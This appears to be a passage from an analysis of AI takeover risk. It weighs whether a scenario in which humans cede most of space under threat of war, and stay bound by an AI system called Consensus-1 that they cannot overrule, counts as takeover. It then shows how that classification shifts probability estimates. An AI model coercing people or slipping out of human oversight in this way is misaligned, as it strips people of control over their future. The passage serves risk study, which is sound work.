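The scenario's ending falls between these cases. People keep Earth, and a US-led government still has real influence over what happens there and in a quarter of space. But they gave up the rest of space under threat of war and can't get it back. The White House agreed to this without most of humanity knowing about the deal. People's control of their remaining share also depends on Consensus-1, which they can't overrule. The outcome would probably not count as a takeover if Consensus-1 kept to the treaty and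 otherwise left people alone, but it would count as one if Consensus-1's designers could use it to direct human affairs.

Whether a deal counts as containment can greatly change an estimate of takeover risk. Suppose a mixed world has a 70% chance that aligned systems contain the misaligned ones completely, a 20% chance of a deal like the one in the scenario, and a 10% chance of an outright takeover. The takeover risk is then 10% if the deal counts as containment and 30% if it doesn't. An analyst should therefore give deals their own branch, with a probability and the share of future resources that people keep. If people lose three-quarters of the world's future resources in a deal and all of them in a takeover, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1, or 25%.
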